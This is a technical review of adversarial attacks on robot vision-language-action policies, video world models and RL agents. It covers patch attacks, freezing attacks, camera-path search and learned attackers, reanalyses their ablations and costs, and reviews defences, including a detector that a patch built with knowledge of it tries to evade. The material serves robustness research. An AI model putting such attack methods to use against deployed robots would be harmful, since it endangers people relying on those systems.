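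The OpenVLA victims are derived from the surrogate, so the attacker has in effect already seen a similar model. π0 is a stricter test, and the patch lowers the robot's performance there by only 6 to 8.5 points. In the simulated setting, UPA-RFAS beats UADA on π0 by 2.5 points, about one standard error.

Some of each drop may come from just having an object in the picture. Lu and colleagues chose patch positions that do not hide the task objects, but their transfer results include no random patch for comparison. They also tried the patch on a real robot, which failed every attempt at three tasks, but this demonstration was small and also lacked a random patch.

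### The ablation and its standard error

To find out what each part contributes, Lu and colleagues removed one at a time and attacked OpenVLA-oft in the physical setting.

| Version | Task success | Change from full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 61.50% | |
| Without the lower level | 62.25% | +0.75 |
| Without attention term (PAD) | 62.50% | +1.00 |
| Without semantic term (PSM) | 63.50% | +2.00 |
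| Without the size term of $J_{\text{tr}}$ | 64.00% | +2.50 |
| Without the contrastive term of $J_{\text{tr}}$ | 70.75% | +9.25 |
| Without $J_{\text{tr}}$ | 85.75% | +24.25 |

The paper concludes that every part strengthens the attack. But each figure comes from 400 attempts, and a success rate near 62% then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.615\times0.385}{400}}\approx0.024,$$

or 2.4 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3.4 points if the attempts are independent. Removing the lower level changed the result by 0.75 points, less than a quarter of that. The data are compatible with anything from a lower level that costs the attack 6 points to one that adds 7. Confirming a true effect of 0.75 points would take about 34,000 attempts for each version. On one of the four suites, the attack was stronger without the lower level.

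By the same calculation, the effects of PAD, PSM and the size term could also be chance. Only removing the contrastive term, or all of $J_{\text{tr}}$, made a clear difference. $J_{\text{tr}}$ is the lower level's only objective, so removing it also removes that level, but the second row of the table suggests that this accounts for little of the 24 points.

Lu and colleagues also varied the budget of the lower level's perturbation:

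| Budget $\varepsilon_\sigma$ | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 62.75% | 61.50% | 58.00% | 60.50% | 61.50% |

They take this to mean that a moderate budget works best, since a perturbation that is too small poses no challenge and one that is too large produces unrealistic images. They may be right, in which case the main experiments, which used 2/255, may have understated how much the lower level helps. But the five results have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, less than the 2.4 expected from sampling error alone if the budget had no effect.

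These error estimates leave out differences between training runs, which can be larger. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their own attack four times from different random starts. On the model π0.5, the average damage was 40 points, with a spread of about 7. Lu and colleagues' test of the stock phrases in PSM hints at the same problem. Task success rose to 71.25% with verbs only and 75% with directions only, although it was 63.50% with PSM removed entirely. Either badly chosen phrases make the attack weaker than using none, or the patches vary a good deal from run to run.

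Patch size had a much larger effect than the lower level. Success was 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image, 61.50% at 5%, 39.00% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%.

### Tests by other researchers

Liu and colleagues ran UPA-RFAS and EDPA, a single-level patch attack from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, against π0 and π0.5. Both attacks target features, but EDPA's contrastive loss compares regions within one image rather than comparing different images. EDPA's other loss disturbs the match between the image and the instruction.

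| Attack | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 89.75% | 94.00% |
| Random patches | 72.50% | 86.50% |
| UPA-RFAS | 63.25% | 83.50% |
| EDPA | 49.25% | 68.25% |

UPA-RFAS was only slightly better than random patches on π0.5, and EDPA, the simpler attack, did more damage to both models. EDPA had an advantage because it used more than one patch, while UPA-RFAS used only one. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested both objectives on a simulated tablecloth under the objects, with the same training images and number of updates. EDPA still did more damage, reducing success rates to 14% and 57%, compared with 25% and 64% for UPA-RFAS.

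The ranking was reversed in a test by Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. Their attacker has no VLA model, only the public vision-language model from which developers trained the victim. PAD and PSM do not apply in that setting, so Pang and colleagues kept only the feature terms of UPA-RFAS. OpenVLA's task success was 69% without a patch, 49% with a random patch, 46% under EDPA and 42% under the reduced UPA-RFAS. Pang and colleagues' own single-level attack lowered it to 33%.

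None of their patches had much effect on π0.5. Its success rate was 93% with the UPA-RFAS patch and 95% with a random patch. Pang and colleagues suggest this may be because training π0.5 changed much of the original model's internal representation, and because π0.5 produces actions by removing noise step by step, which may smooth out disturbances from the image.

The second explanation cannot be complete. Liu and colleagues optimised a tablecloth on OpenVLA-oft with a single-level feature objective, and it cut π0.5's success rate to 49%, from 93% with a plain cloth. The cloth appears in both of the robot's cameras and typically fills a fifth to two fifths of the wrist camera's view. Covering more of the image seems to let an attack succeed where a small patch fails, which fits Lu and colleagues' results for larger patches.

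### Retraining the vision encoder

The paper that introduced EDPA also proposed a defence against patches, in October 2025. It retrains only the vision encoder $E$, starting from the original encoder $E_0$, so that a patched image $x_\delta$ gives the same features as the clean image $x$:

$$\min_E\ \mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\|E(x)-E_0(x)\|_2^2+\tfrac12\|E(x_\delta)-E_0(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The first term preserves the original features of clean images, so the rest of the model needs no retraining. The patches come from EDPA, which updates the patch once for each update of the encoder and restarts it from random noise every 1,000 encoder updates. This adversarial training is itself a bi-level problem, with the patch optimised at the lower level.

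The tests covered only OpenVLA, against EDPA, UADA, UPA and random noise, and did not include UMA, TMA or UPA-RFAS. Retraining almost cancelled the effect of random patches, but it restored less than half of the model's normal success under any deliberate attack. Filtering the image takes less work than retraining but can't replace it, since *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports that JPEG compression and blurring give limited protection against patches.

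The defence also suggests a better experiment for UPA-RFAS. Lu and colleagues ruled out a robust surrogate because training a whole VLA model takes so much compute, but their $J_{\text{tr}}$ uses only the encoder and projector. An attacker could retrain just the encoder, as the defence does, and optimise the patch against it. Neither paper tries this, although it would show whether surrogate robustness helps a patch transfer between VLA models.

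### Checking the image against the joints

A patch can change where a robot appears to be in the image, but it cannot change the readings of the sensors in the robot's joints. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use this to detect attacks. (Proprioception is the sense of where one's own body is.) Their method works in four steps:

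1. Use the joint angles and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear.
2. Score how closely the features in each image region resemble those of a robot rather than a background, using statistics from clean images.
3. Measure how far the robot-like regions lie, on average, from the expected position, and raise an alarm if the distance is too large.
4. After an alarm, find the regions that contribute most to the mismatch and block the encoder's attention to them, a few at a time, until the mismatch falls below the threshold.

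The method works because transferable patches tend to create robot-like features or suppress the real ones. Lu and colleagues point out that their patch, unlike UADA's, does not look like a gripper, but Wang, Xu and Li found that it has similar robot-like effects on the encoder's features.

The next table shows average task success without and with each defence. Dashes mark untested attacks. Each paper uses its own patches, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

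| Patch | Encoder retraining, OpenVLA | Consistency check, OpenVLA | Consistency check, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% → 73% | 68% → 68% | 92% → 92% |
| Random noise | 53% → 73% | – | – |
| UADA | 3% → 22% | 0% → 64% | – |
| UPA | 3% → 39% | 5% → 62% | – |
| UMA | – | 0% → 61% | – |
| TMA | – | 0% → 65% | – |
| EDPA | 0% → 34% | 0% → 62% | 82% → 92% |
| UPA-RFAS | – | 0% → 63% | 76% → 92% |

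Wang, Xu and Li also tested VLA-Hijack and a "phantom robot", a picture of a second arm. On a real arm, a UPA patch cut the robot's successes from 19 in 20 attempts to 5. With the defence on, the detector caught the patch every time and the robot succeeded 16 times.

They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector by adding its mismatch score to UADA's loss. Patches that evaded detection did little more damage than random noise. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one single-level attack on one model and one suite. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that the detector would miss a patch that changes how the robot perceives the cup it should pick up but not how it perceives its own arm. They expect such patches to be harder to transfer, because the attacker would have to know the task.

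## What the second level adds and what it costs

The six attacks nest their problems in different ways, and one, SA-RL, has no second level while the victim stays fixed. For comparison, *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) presents a seventh attack, on models that predict future video from one image and a series of camera movements. The attack's lower level searches for camera movements under which it works badly.

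| Attack | Upper level | Lower level | Same objective? | How the attacker solves the lower level | Does its response enter the gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max on classifiers | One perturbation, to lower the weighted loss | Weights on the targets, to raise it | Yes | One gradient step per round | No |
| SA-RL | Attacker network, to lower the victim's return | None | – | – | – |
| PA-AD | Direction of the push, to lower the return | Perturbation, to push the victim that way | No | Usually one FGSM step | No, but the director learns its effect by trial and error |
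| RAT | Weights on states, to raise the learned reward | Attacker network, to imitate the intention policy | No, but nearly | One gradient step | Yes, through that step |
| FreezeVLA | Image, to make freezing likely | Wording of 20 instructions, to make it unlikely | Yes | Greedy synonym swaps | No |
| UPA-RFAS | Patch, to disturb features, attention and meaning | Faint noise on each image, to restore the features | Partly | Eight PGD steps | No |
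| BadWorld | Image, to spoil the predicted video | Camera path, to preserve it | Yes | Evolutionary search | No |

Only RAT computes a hypergradient. Four of the others hold the lower-level solution fixed and take an ordinary gradient. For the three whose two levels share an objective, this gradient would be correct if the attacker solved the lower level exactly. In FreezeVLA, the lower-level solution has no useful derivative anyway, because a small change to the image usually leaves the chosen words unchanged.

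In these four attacks, the lower level mostly produces training material, such as sentences or camera paths, which the upper level treats as fixed. A method that needs less computation might produce material that works just as well.

### BadWorld: searching for resistant camera paths

A visual world model takes a starting image and a series of controls, such as camera movements or key presses, and generates the video that follows. Developers use such models for games, robotics and driving simulation. Although a world model is not a policy, attacking one is similar to the problem in FreezeVLA, because the attacker must fix the image before the user chooses the controls.

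The models that Shen and colleagues attack generate video in short chunks. Each chunk starts as random noise, which the model removes in steps. At every step the network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and size of the next change. The attack makes this velocity as small as possible, so the model removes too little noise and the picture turns grey and shapeless. Later chunks build on earlier ones, so the damage accumulates. With $v$ for the predicted velocity, $\tau$ for the camera path and $\mathcal T$ for the set of allowed paths, the problem is

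$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\ \mathbb E\big[\|v(x+\delta,\tau)\|_2^2\big],$$

where the average is over random noise and over the early steps of noise removal. The budget is 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, about three times FreezeVLA's.

A camera path consists of three numbers (turn, forward movement and sideways movement) for each of eight frames, 24 in all. Computing gradients with respect to the path is impractical, so the lower level uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method. It draws random paths and scores each by the velocity that remains under the current perturbation. It then shifts its sampling towards the highest-scoring paths and learns which movements tend to score well together. The best paths go into a pool that the image steps draw from.

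Two shortcuts may weaken this search. By default, each path's score comes from a single noise sample, so a path may rank high by luck. The attack also uses random paths for early chunks of the video and the pool only for later ones.

The single-level version differs only in drawing a fresh random path at each of its 300 steps. Shen and colleagues compared the two on Astra, a world model with continuous camera control, using 100 images with three paths each. They then tested seven paths on each of the ten images where the single-level attack had done worst. A lower number means a stronger attack in every row of the table except the last.

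| Measure | No attack | Single-level | Bi-level | Single-level, ten resistant images | Bi-level, ten resistant images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the starting background | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| Background consistency | 0.915 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.501 | 0.405 | 0.396 | 0.440 | 0.425 |
| Imaging quality | 0.690 | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
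| Similarity of first and last frames | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| Geometric inconsistency | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.256 |

The second level's overall gains are small, though Shen and colleagues call them "moderate". On the full set, it accounts for 1% to 9% of the total damage on five of the six measures and weakens the attack on the sixth, imaging quality. The average over all six is about 3%.

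Doubling the budget lowered background consistency from 0.845 to 0.794 and raised geometric inconsistency from 0.264 to 0.291, so the single-level attack had left room for further damage. This contradicts their explanation that the gains were small because little room remained.

Some of these differences, such as a change of 0.001 in geometric inconsistency, are also too small to interpret. When Shen and colleagues cut the budget from 0.05 to 0.03, geometric inconsistency rose from 0.264 to 0.272, although a smaller budget gives the attacker fewer options. Either the score varies by chance or it is only loosely related to the strength of the attack.

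The gains on the ten resistant images are larger on most measures. The paper states that every measure got worse on these images, but imaging quality stayed at 0.556. Some of the ten may have been selected because the single-level attack had an unlucky run on them, in which case a second single-level run would also have done better. The images were not especially resistant in the new test, where their background consistency of 0.845 equalled the average for all 100. Running the single-level attack again on the same ten images would show how much of the gain comes from the search.

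### The gains side by side

The studies measure success in different units, so the last column of the next table gives each gain as a share of the full attack's effect. For example, the full UPA-RFAS attack lowered task success by 35.5 points, of which the lower level accounts for 0.75 points, or 2%.

| Attack | Measure | Without the second level | With it | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
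| PA-AD | Score of a robust RoadRunner agent (39,102 without an attack) | 9,808 | 1,366 | 22% |
| Min-max on classifiers | CIFAR-10 images that fool all four networks | 73.3% | 84.4% | 13% |
| FreezeVLA | Freezing, generated instructions | 70.9% | 76.2% | 7% |
| RAT | Success on four tasks | 86.4% | 89.9% | 4% |
| BadWorld | Six measures of video quality | – | – | 3% |
| UPA-RFAS | Task success on OpenVLA-oft (97% without an attack) | 62.25% | 61.50% | 2% |

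Some of these figures depend on the choice of experiment. The min-max attack's share would be 47% on MNIST, and FreezeVLA's would be 22% with random instructions. The bottom three gains may be zero. UPA-RFAS's is well within sampling error. Bai and colleagues give no measure of spread for their test without the weighting function, and Shen and colleagues give none for their comparison.

PA-AD's figure also measures something different from the rest, because its comparison removes the upper level, the director that plans ahead, and keeps the gradient-based actor. Removing the actor instead leaves something close to SA-RL. By that comparison, the second level greatly strengthened the attack on most Atari games and on the Ant robot but weakened it on HalfCheetah.

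For the bottom four attacks, an ordinary design choice mattered far more than the second level. That choice was using many instructions in FreezeVLA, the intention policy in RAT, the feature objective in UPA-RFAS, and attacking only the early steps of noise removal in BadWorld. When Shen and colleagues spread BadWorld's attack evenly over all steps, geometric inconsistency fell from 0.264 to 0.167, almost the level of an unattacked video.

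### Do few or unrepresentative targets explain the gains?

The differences may arise because a second level helps most when the attacker's fixed targets are few or unlike those in the test. Searching for resistant cases would then fill gaps in the sample of targets, and a large, varied sample would have few gaps.

BadWorld fits this pattern well, since its single-level version already trains against 300 random camera paths and the search adds little. DM-UAP, the universal attack that alters its surrogate during training, also fits. Its lead over the best earlier method fell from about 12 points with 500 training images to under 3 with 10,000.

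FreezeVLA allows a closer test, because Wang and colleagues started with the same 20 random instructions and tried two separate changes. One replaced them with generated instructions, which suit the scene better, and the other kept them and added the min-max search. If the search makes up for poor instructions, it should help most in the LIBERO suites where better instructions also help most. The table gives both gains in percentage points for each suite.

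| Suite | SpatialVLA: generated instructions | SpatialVLA: min-max | π0: generated instructions | π0: min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +43.7 | +23.8 | +32.8 | +19.9 |
| Object | +19.1 | +18.7 | +39.1 | +38.3 |
| Long tasks | +14.1 | +14.9 | +23.4 | +29.3 |
| Spatial | +7.3 | +7.0 | −0.4 | +27.7 |

On SpatialVLA, the two gains rank the suites in the same order and differ by less than a point on three of the four. This is partly because both gains are measured from the same baseline, so an unusually low baseline would inflate both. Still, the match suggests that the search and the generated instructions provide much the same benefit. The pattern is weaker on π0, mainly because of the Spatial suite, where generated instructions produced no gain and min-max added almost 28 points. The generated instructions may have been unrepresentative there as well, but the search may also do something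 that ordinary variety does not. The third model, OpenVLA, provides little evidence because both gains were below 2 points on every suite.

Having few targets is not enough to make the second level useful. With a single random instruction, where the search stays near that one sentence, FreezeVLA did no better than plain PGD on SpatialVLA, while with 20 it led the matching single-level attack by 16 points. In the classifier experiments, min-max barely beat averaging on pairs of images, where an average has little chance to hide a failure, but gained 14 to 16 points on groups of five.

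The classifier results need a different explanation. In those experiments, the attacker trains on the same networks and images used in the test, so the targets cannot be unrepresentative. Min-max does better because an attack succeeds in the test only when one perturbation fools every target, and averaging does not optimise for that. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead counted successes on individual images, in groups of ten, min-max did worse than averaging on three of the four networks.

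UPA-RFAS looks like a counterexample. The attacker has one surrogate, which may differ greatly from the victim, yet the lower level made no detectable difference. A likely reason is that this lower level adds noise to the image, while the change between training and test is in the network. DM-UAP varies the network's weights as well as the image, and FreezeVLA varies the instruction, which the attacker cannot predict. A narrower explanation therefore fits better: a search for resistant cases helps when the test contains cases missing from the attacker's sample and the search can find similar ones.

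This leaves out PA-AD and RAT, neither of which searches for resistant cases. PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL depends mainly on the size of the observation. RAT's two objectives are nearly the same, so its weighting function has little to correct.

### What the second level costs

| Attack | Without the second level | With it | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max on classifiers | 1 unit of time | 1.31 units | For each image or group |
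| BMAT (learned starting point for PGD) | 0.35 seconds | 1.49 seconds | For each image |
| DM-UAP | 28 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | Once per surrogate |
| PA-AD, Atari | No training | 5 million frames | Once per victim |
| FreezeVLA | 2,000 gradients | 22,000 gradients and at least 20,000 forward passes | For each image |
| UPA-RFAS | 100,000 patch steps | 100,000 patch steps and 16,000 noise steps | Once per patch |

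The FreezeVLA figures follow from its published algorithm. In each of 100 rounds, the attacker goes through 20 instructions ten times and computes a gradient each time to choose a word. It then computes one image gradient per instruction. The total is

$$100\times(10\times20+20)=22{,}000$$

gradient computations for one image. The single-level attack with 20 instructions needs only the image gradients, 2,000 in all, and PGD with one instruction needs 100. FreezeVLA must also run the model forward after every word swap to check whether freezing has become less likely, which adds at least 20,000 passes. If a gradient costs two or three times as much as a forward pass, FreezeVLA does 14 to 16 times the work of the single-level attack.

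An efficient program could narrow the gap by encoding the image once per round, since it stays the same throughout the word swaps, and by using one gradient to choose several words. Wang and colleagues report no running times, only that they used a cluster of 32 GPUs. The largest setting they tried, with 300 image steps and 30 word steps, would need 186,000 gradients per image.

In UPA-RFAS, by contrast, Lu and colleagues took only eight noise steps for every 50 patch steps, so the lower level accounts for 14% of all steps. Its share of the computation is probably smaller still, because the noise steps involve only the vision encoder and projector, while the patch steps also need attention weights from the language model. Dropping the lower level would save little computation, although the ablation gives no reason to keep it.

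BadWorld's search needs only forward passes, one for each path it tries. Shen and colleagues do not state how many paths they tried or how long an attack took. CMA-ES usually defaults to 13 candidates per generation for 24 variables, so ten generations would take 130 passes for each pool of paths. The total would depend on how often the attack repeats the search.

### Training costs for learned attackers

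The main drawback of a learned attacker is the amount of experience it needs. Sun and colleagues, for example, gave both SA-RL and PA-AD 5 million frames for each attack on a DQN agent. Searching for good settings multiplies this amount. At the speeds Sun and colleagues measured on Ant, the 100 or more SA-RL attackers that Zhang and colleagues trained per victim would take at least 488 hours. Sun and colleagues' own 50 PA-AD attackers would take 188 hours, though the runs can go in parallel. Training only one network takes far less experience but may produce a weak attack, as most SA-RL settings did on Walker2d. A defender who trains against these attackers has to train them as well as the victim.

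RAT adds a need for human judgement. Bai and colleagues used 9,000 preference labels for each manipulation task and between 1,000 and 7,000 for the opposite tasks. Each label compares two segments of 50 steps. A script supplied these labels, but a person who took ten seconds per comparison would need 25 hours to label 9,000 pairs.

The attack succeeds less often with fewer labels. On the manipulation version of Drawer Open, its success rate rose from 66% with 3,000 labels to 87% with 5,000 and 97% with 9,000. On the opposite version of Faucet Close, it rose from 70% with 1,000 labels to 95% with 5,000, then stopped rising.

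The labels, however, are used to learn the reward, which SA-RL and PA-AD also needed in the same experiments. The second level adds only an occasional update of the weighting function, and each update uses one batch of stored states. RAT's second level therefore takes little computation, but it also has a small effect. On Drawer Open, removing it lowered success by about 8 points, while cutting the labels from 9,000 to 5,000 lowered success by about 10.

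### Paying once or paying for every image

Whether an attack is feasible depends on when the computation has to happen. At each time step, a trained SA-RL or RAT attacker needs only one pass through a small network, while PA-AD needs a pass through its director and at least one gradient through the victim. A finished UPA-RFAS patch needs no further computation, however many images it appears in.

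FreezeVLA has to be run again for every new image. At ten gradients per second, an assumed speed for a model of this size, PGD with one instruction would take 10 seconds, the single-level attack with 20 instructions would take 3 minutes 20 seconds, and FreezeVLA would take 37 minutes plus any forward checks. OpenVLA receives a new image about six times a second, so none of these attacks could run in real time. The attacker would have to know the camera's view in advance, for example because the robot always starts from the same position. If the robot stayed frozen and the scene didn't change, one run of the attack would cover many time steps.

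Over many images, optimising once takes far less computation than optimising for each image. UPA-RFAS uses two images per step, so its 116,000 steps require 232,000 image gradients, about as many as FreezeVLA needs for 11 images. The two attacks have different goals, so this compares only their computation.

### Would the simpler attack catch up with the same computation?

Wang and colleagues gave every attack the same number of image steps and called this a fair comparison. But FreezeVLA required at least 11 times as much computation as the single-level attack with 20 instructions. With the same number of gradients, the single-level attack could have run for 1,100 steps instead of 100, or used 220 instructions instead of 20. It could also have started from 11 random perturbations and kept the best result.

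Longer runs look promising. FreezeVLA's success rate kept rising up to about 200 image steps, so 100 steps were too few for that attack and may have been too few for the simpler one. Extra instructions look less promising, because FreezeVLA gained little after the first ten or so. However, the search had already reworded those instructions hundreds of times, and a sample of fixed instructions may need to be larger before adding more stops helping.

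Liu, Guo and Gao's comparison of BMAT with PGD on classifiers is fairer because both attacks had the same number of backward passes. BMAT still clearly outperformed PGD, although it also had access to a second network.

The objection is weak for the min-max attack on classifiers. This attack needs only 31% more computation than the single-level attack, which minimises a different quantity. More steps help an attack that has not finished optimising, but they cannot correct its objective, as in the earlier two-target example.

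The same reasoning applies to short-sighted attacks on reinforcement-learning agents. Thirty steps of PGD may find nearly the strongest push towards a given action, but taking more steps will not show that a different action would do more damage later. A simpler attacker could use the extra computation for tuning instead, and may not need more tuning than a planner does. In Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou's re-test, the short-sighted robust Sarsa attack did the most damage in 10 of 18 cases, although they tried only 432 versions of it per victim, compared with 600 of SA-RL and 1,296 of PA-AD.

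The UPA-RFAS ablation removes only 14% of the steps, so it happens to compare two versions that use nearly equal computation, and the simpler version did about as well. In Liu, Li and colleagues' tablecloth test, the single-level EDPA objective did more damage than UPA-RFAS with the same number of updates to the cloth. EDPA had no lower level to solve, so it probably used less computation in total.

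### An experiment that would settle it

FreezeVLA is the best candidate for a direct test because it requires a lot of extra computation for a small but probably real gain. Every version in the table below would use 22,000 gradients per image and start from instructions generated for the scene.

| Version | Instructions | Image steps | What a tie with min-max would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 20, reworded to resist the attack | 100 | – |
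| Longer run | The same 20 throughout | 1,100 | The gain comes from extra work on the image |
| Larger sample | 220 throughout | 100 | More instructions can replace the search |
| Fresh sample | 20 drawn from a large pool at each step | 1,100 | Random variety is enough, as in BadWorld |
| Random rewording | 20, with synonyms swapped at random | 1,100 | Varied wording helps, but resistant wording does not |

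To also account for FreezeVLA's forward checks, the versions with 1,100 steps should get about 1,500, and the larger sample should have about 300 instructions. Generating that many is easy, since the paper's appendix already lists 200 written by o3, about 25 for each of eight scenes.

All versions should attack the same images, with step sizes chosen on a separate set. The researchers should test each finished image under all ten instructions in its suite, which takes only ten forward passes and would also show whether any image works under every instruction. They should record success throughout each run, since min-max might perform better than the other versions with little computation but not with a lot, or the reverse.

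If the samples are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between success rates near 75% requires about 1,200 images per version. Using the same images for every version should reduce that number. Five versions with 1,200 images each would need 132 million gradients. At ten gradients per second on each GPU, a cluster as large as Wang and colleagues used would finish in about five days.

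## How nested attacks compare with gradient attacks in robustness evaluations

An attacker needs only one attack that works. Someone who measures a policy's robustness needs the strongest attack the budget allows, because the quantity of interest is

$$J_{\min}(\pi)=\min_{\nu}\ J(\pi\circ\nu)\quad\text{with}\quad \nu(s)\in B(s),$$

where $J$ is the average return. No attack within the budget can push the return below this minimum, so every measured score is an upper bound on worst-case performance. A weak attack gives a loose bound and makes the policy look safer than it is.

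Two defences can also be ranked in the wrong order when the bounds are loose. Andam and colleagues compared PA-ATLA with their own defence, Advis, which reweights ordinary training episodes to estimate the return under attack. The table gives the lowest return each type of attack achieved on Walker2d.

| Victim | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 1624 | 4701 | 3737 | 1624 |
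| Advis | 3190 | 2155 | 3620 | 2155 |

An evaluator who used only SA-RL would have preferred PA-ATLA by more than 2,500 points, and one who used only PA-AD would have preferred it slightly. Both would have missed its weakness against Robust Sarsa (RS), the simplest of the three attacks. PA-ATLA trains its victims against a learned attacker, which may be why they resist learned attackers better than they resist RS.

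### The simpler attacks

Gradient attacks on policies perturb one observation at a time. They differ mainly in what they try to change.

| Attack | Goal when choosing $\hat s$ | Extra learning needed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD on the chosen action | Make the action for the clean observation less likely | None |
| Critic-guided | Lower $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, using the victim's own value estimates | None |
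| Maximal action difference (MAD) | Raise the KL divergence between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$ | None |
| Robust Sarsa (RS) | Lower $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, using newly learned values | A value network for this victim |
| Distribution-aware PGD (DAPGD) | Raise the Bhattacharyya distance between the same two distributions | None |

The critic-guided attack keeps the true state $s$ as the first argument of $Q$ because changing the observation does not move the robot. The perturbed observation affects the value only through the action it causes. The victim's value estimates may be unreliable for actions it seldom takes, so RS learns new ones while the victim's weights stay fixed. A penalty stops these values from changing abruptly with small changes in the action, which makes their gradient a better guide for the attack.

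MAD cannot start its search at the clean observation. The divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero and the search would never move. The solver has to add random noise first. Andam and colleagues found that the original code for SA-PPO's penalty, which solves the same maximisation, scaled this noise wrongly and made it very small early in training. Most later codebases inherited the error. A search that fails this way produces no warning, and in an evaluation it would make the policy look robust.

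On the simulated robot Ant, damage increased in the expected order of MAD, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. The order was less regular for other victims, even among the simplest attacks.

### Attacking the whole action distribution

A policy trained by reinforcement learning often draws its action at random. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, point out that PGD attacks on such policies usually compare one sampled action with another, which reveals little about the rest of the distribution. Their attack, DAPGD, maximises the Bhattacharyya distance instead:

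$$D_B=-\ln\int\sqrt{\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}\;da .$$

The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The next table gives average rewards on three driving tasks for a simulated car, with a budget of 0.1. TPGD is a variant of PGD that maximises the KL divergence.

| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
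| FGSM | 23.1 | 40.9 | 7.5 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.6 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
| TPGD, 50 steps | 20.3 | 33.9 | 6.5 |
| DAPGD, 50 steps | 20.1 | 33.4 | 5.9 |
| DAPGD, 100 steps | 20.0 | 33.5 | 5.4 |

With 50 steps, PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM on every task, probably because PGD samples a new action at each step, so the gradient keeps changing direction. Each step moves an input value by 2/255, or about 0.008. Fifty steps in random directions would typically move it by only 0.055, about half the budget of 0.1, whereas FGSM always moves it by the full budget.

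DAPGD's advantage seems to come mostly from using the whole distribution and little from the choice of distance. If the policy is a normal distribution whose spread does not depend on the observation, as is common for motor commands, the KL divergence is exactly four times the Bhattacharyya distance. Their gradients then have the same signs, so an attack that uses only the signs would take identical steps with either. TPGD's results are close to DAPGD's. However, Duan and colleagues report that the Bhattacharyya distance beat the KL divergence at every number of steps they tried, which suggests either that their policies' spread varies with the observation or that the difference is partly due to chance.

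They also retrained the victims against 50-step PGD. On the Button task, the retrained victim earned 9.3 under that attack, about as much as an ordinary victim earned without an attack, but 7.5 under DAPGD. Testing it only with PGD, the attack used to train it, would have hidden this drop.

In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) object instead that gradient attacks ignore time and treat all inputs alike. In their example, a wheeled robot still reaches its goal when the perturbation covers all its sensors evenly, but fails when the perturbation concentrates on the forward-facing sensors. If the budget caps each reading separately, concentrating the attack gives no advantage, since an attack on all the sensors could include the same changes to the forward ones. In that case, the even attack must have pushed some readings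 in directions that did not help the attack. If the budget caps the total change, concentrating the attack does give an advantage. A comparison of the two attacks therefore has to state which kind of budget it uses.

The STAR attack takes the direction of each change from the gradient and uses reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's return over time. Its theory is seriously flawed because both of its conditions for a successful attack depend on the sum of the attack's changes to the action probabilities. That sum is always zero, since the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the attack. Every attack therefore meets the "necessary" condition, and only an attack that changes nothing meets the "sufficient" one.

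### How much depends on tuning

Learned attackers and RS are both sensitive to their training settings. In two papers from September 2026, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each victim and compared this with the 30, 50 or 216 in earlier work.

These totals overstate the increase because they count each combination of settings three times, once for each random seed. There are 776 different combinations: 432 for PA-AD, 200 for SA-RL and 144 for RS. The SA-RL and PA-AD searches cover at most twice as many combinations as the largest earlier searches, and the RS search covers almost five times as many.

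The evaluations still require considerable computation. Testing one training method on one task took about 1,382 CPU-hours: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for RS. Testing eight methods on three tasks took 33,168 CPU-hours, or almost four years on a single processor. That total excludes training the victims and running the preliminary attacks used to select them.

Random search did not find attacks as strong as those from the full grid. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 or 56 random RS settings per victim, and more attempts brought the result closer to the full grid's but never beat it. Reusing settings from one defence on another also looks risky, because the most damaging 5% of PA-AD settings overlapped little between defences. Some of this mismatch could be chance, since a setting that does well with one random seed may do worse with another. Comparing the best settings from different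 seeds against the same victim would show how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

Andam and colleagues show that averaging an agent's return over many attackers can mislead. Among five agents attacked with 432 PA-AD settings, the one that ranked highest on both mean and median return failed catastrophically under some attackers. They recommend reporting the lowest return and the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a worst fraction of attackers, such as the worst 1% or 5%. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-PPO's penalty when this average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and lost when it covered more.

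If the concern is a deliberate attack, the lowest return is a better main figure to report than the conditional value at risk. The percentage of attackers in a grid doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use them, and adding ineffective settings to the grid would raise the conditional value at risk without making the policy any safer. That measure is more useful for showing how easily an attacker can find a damaging setting.

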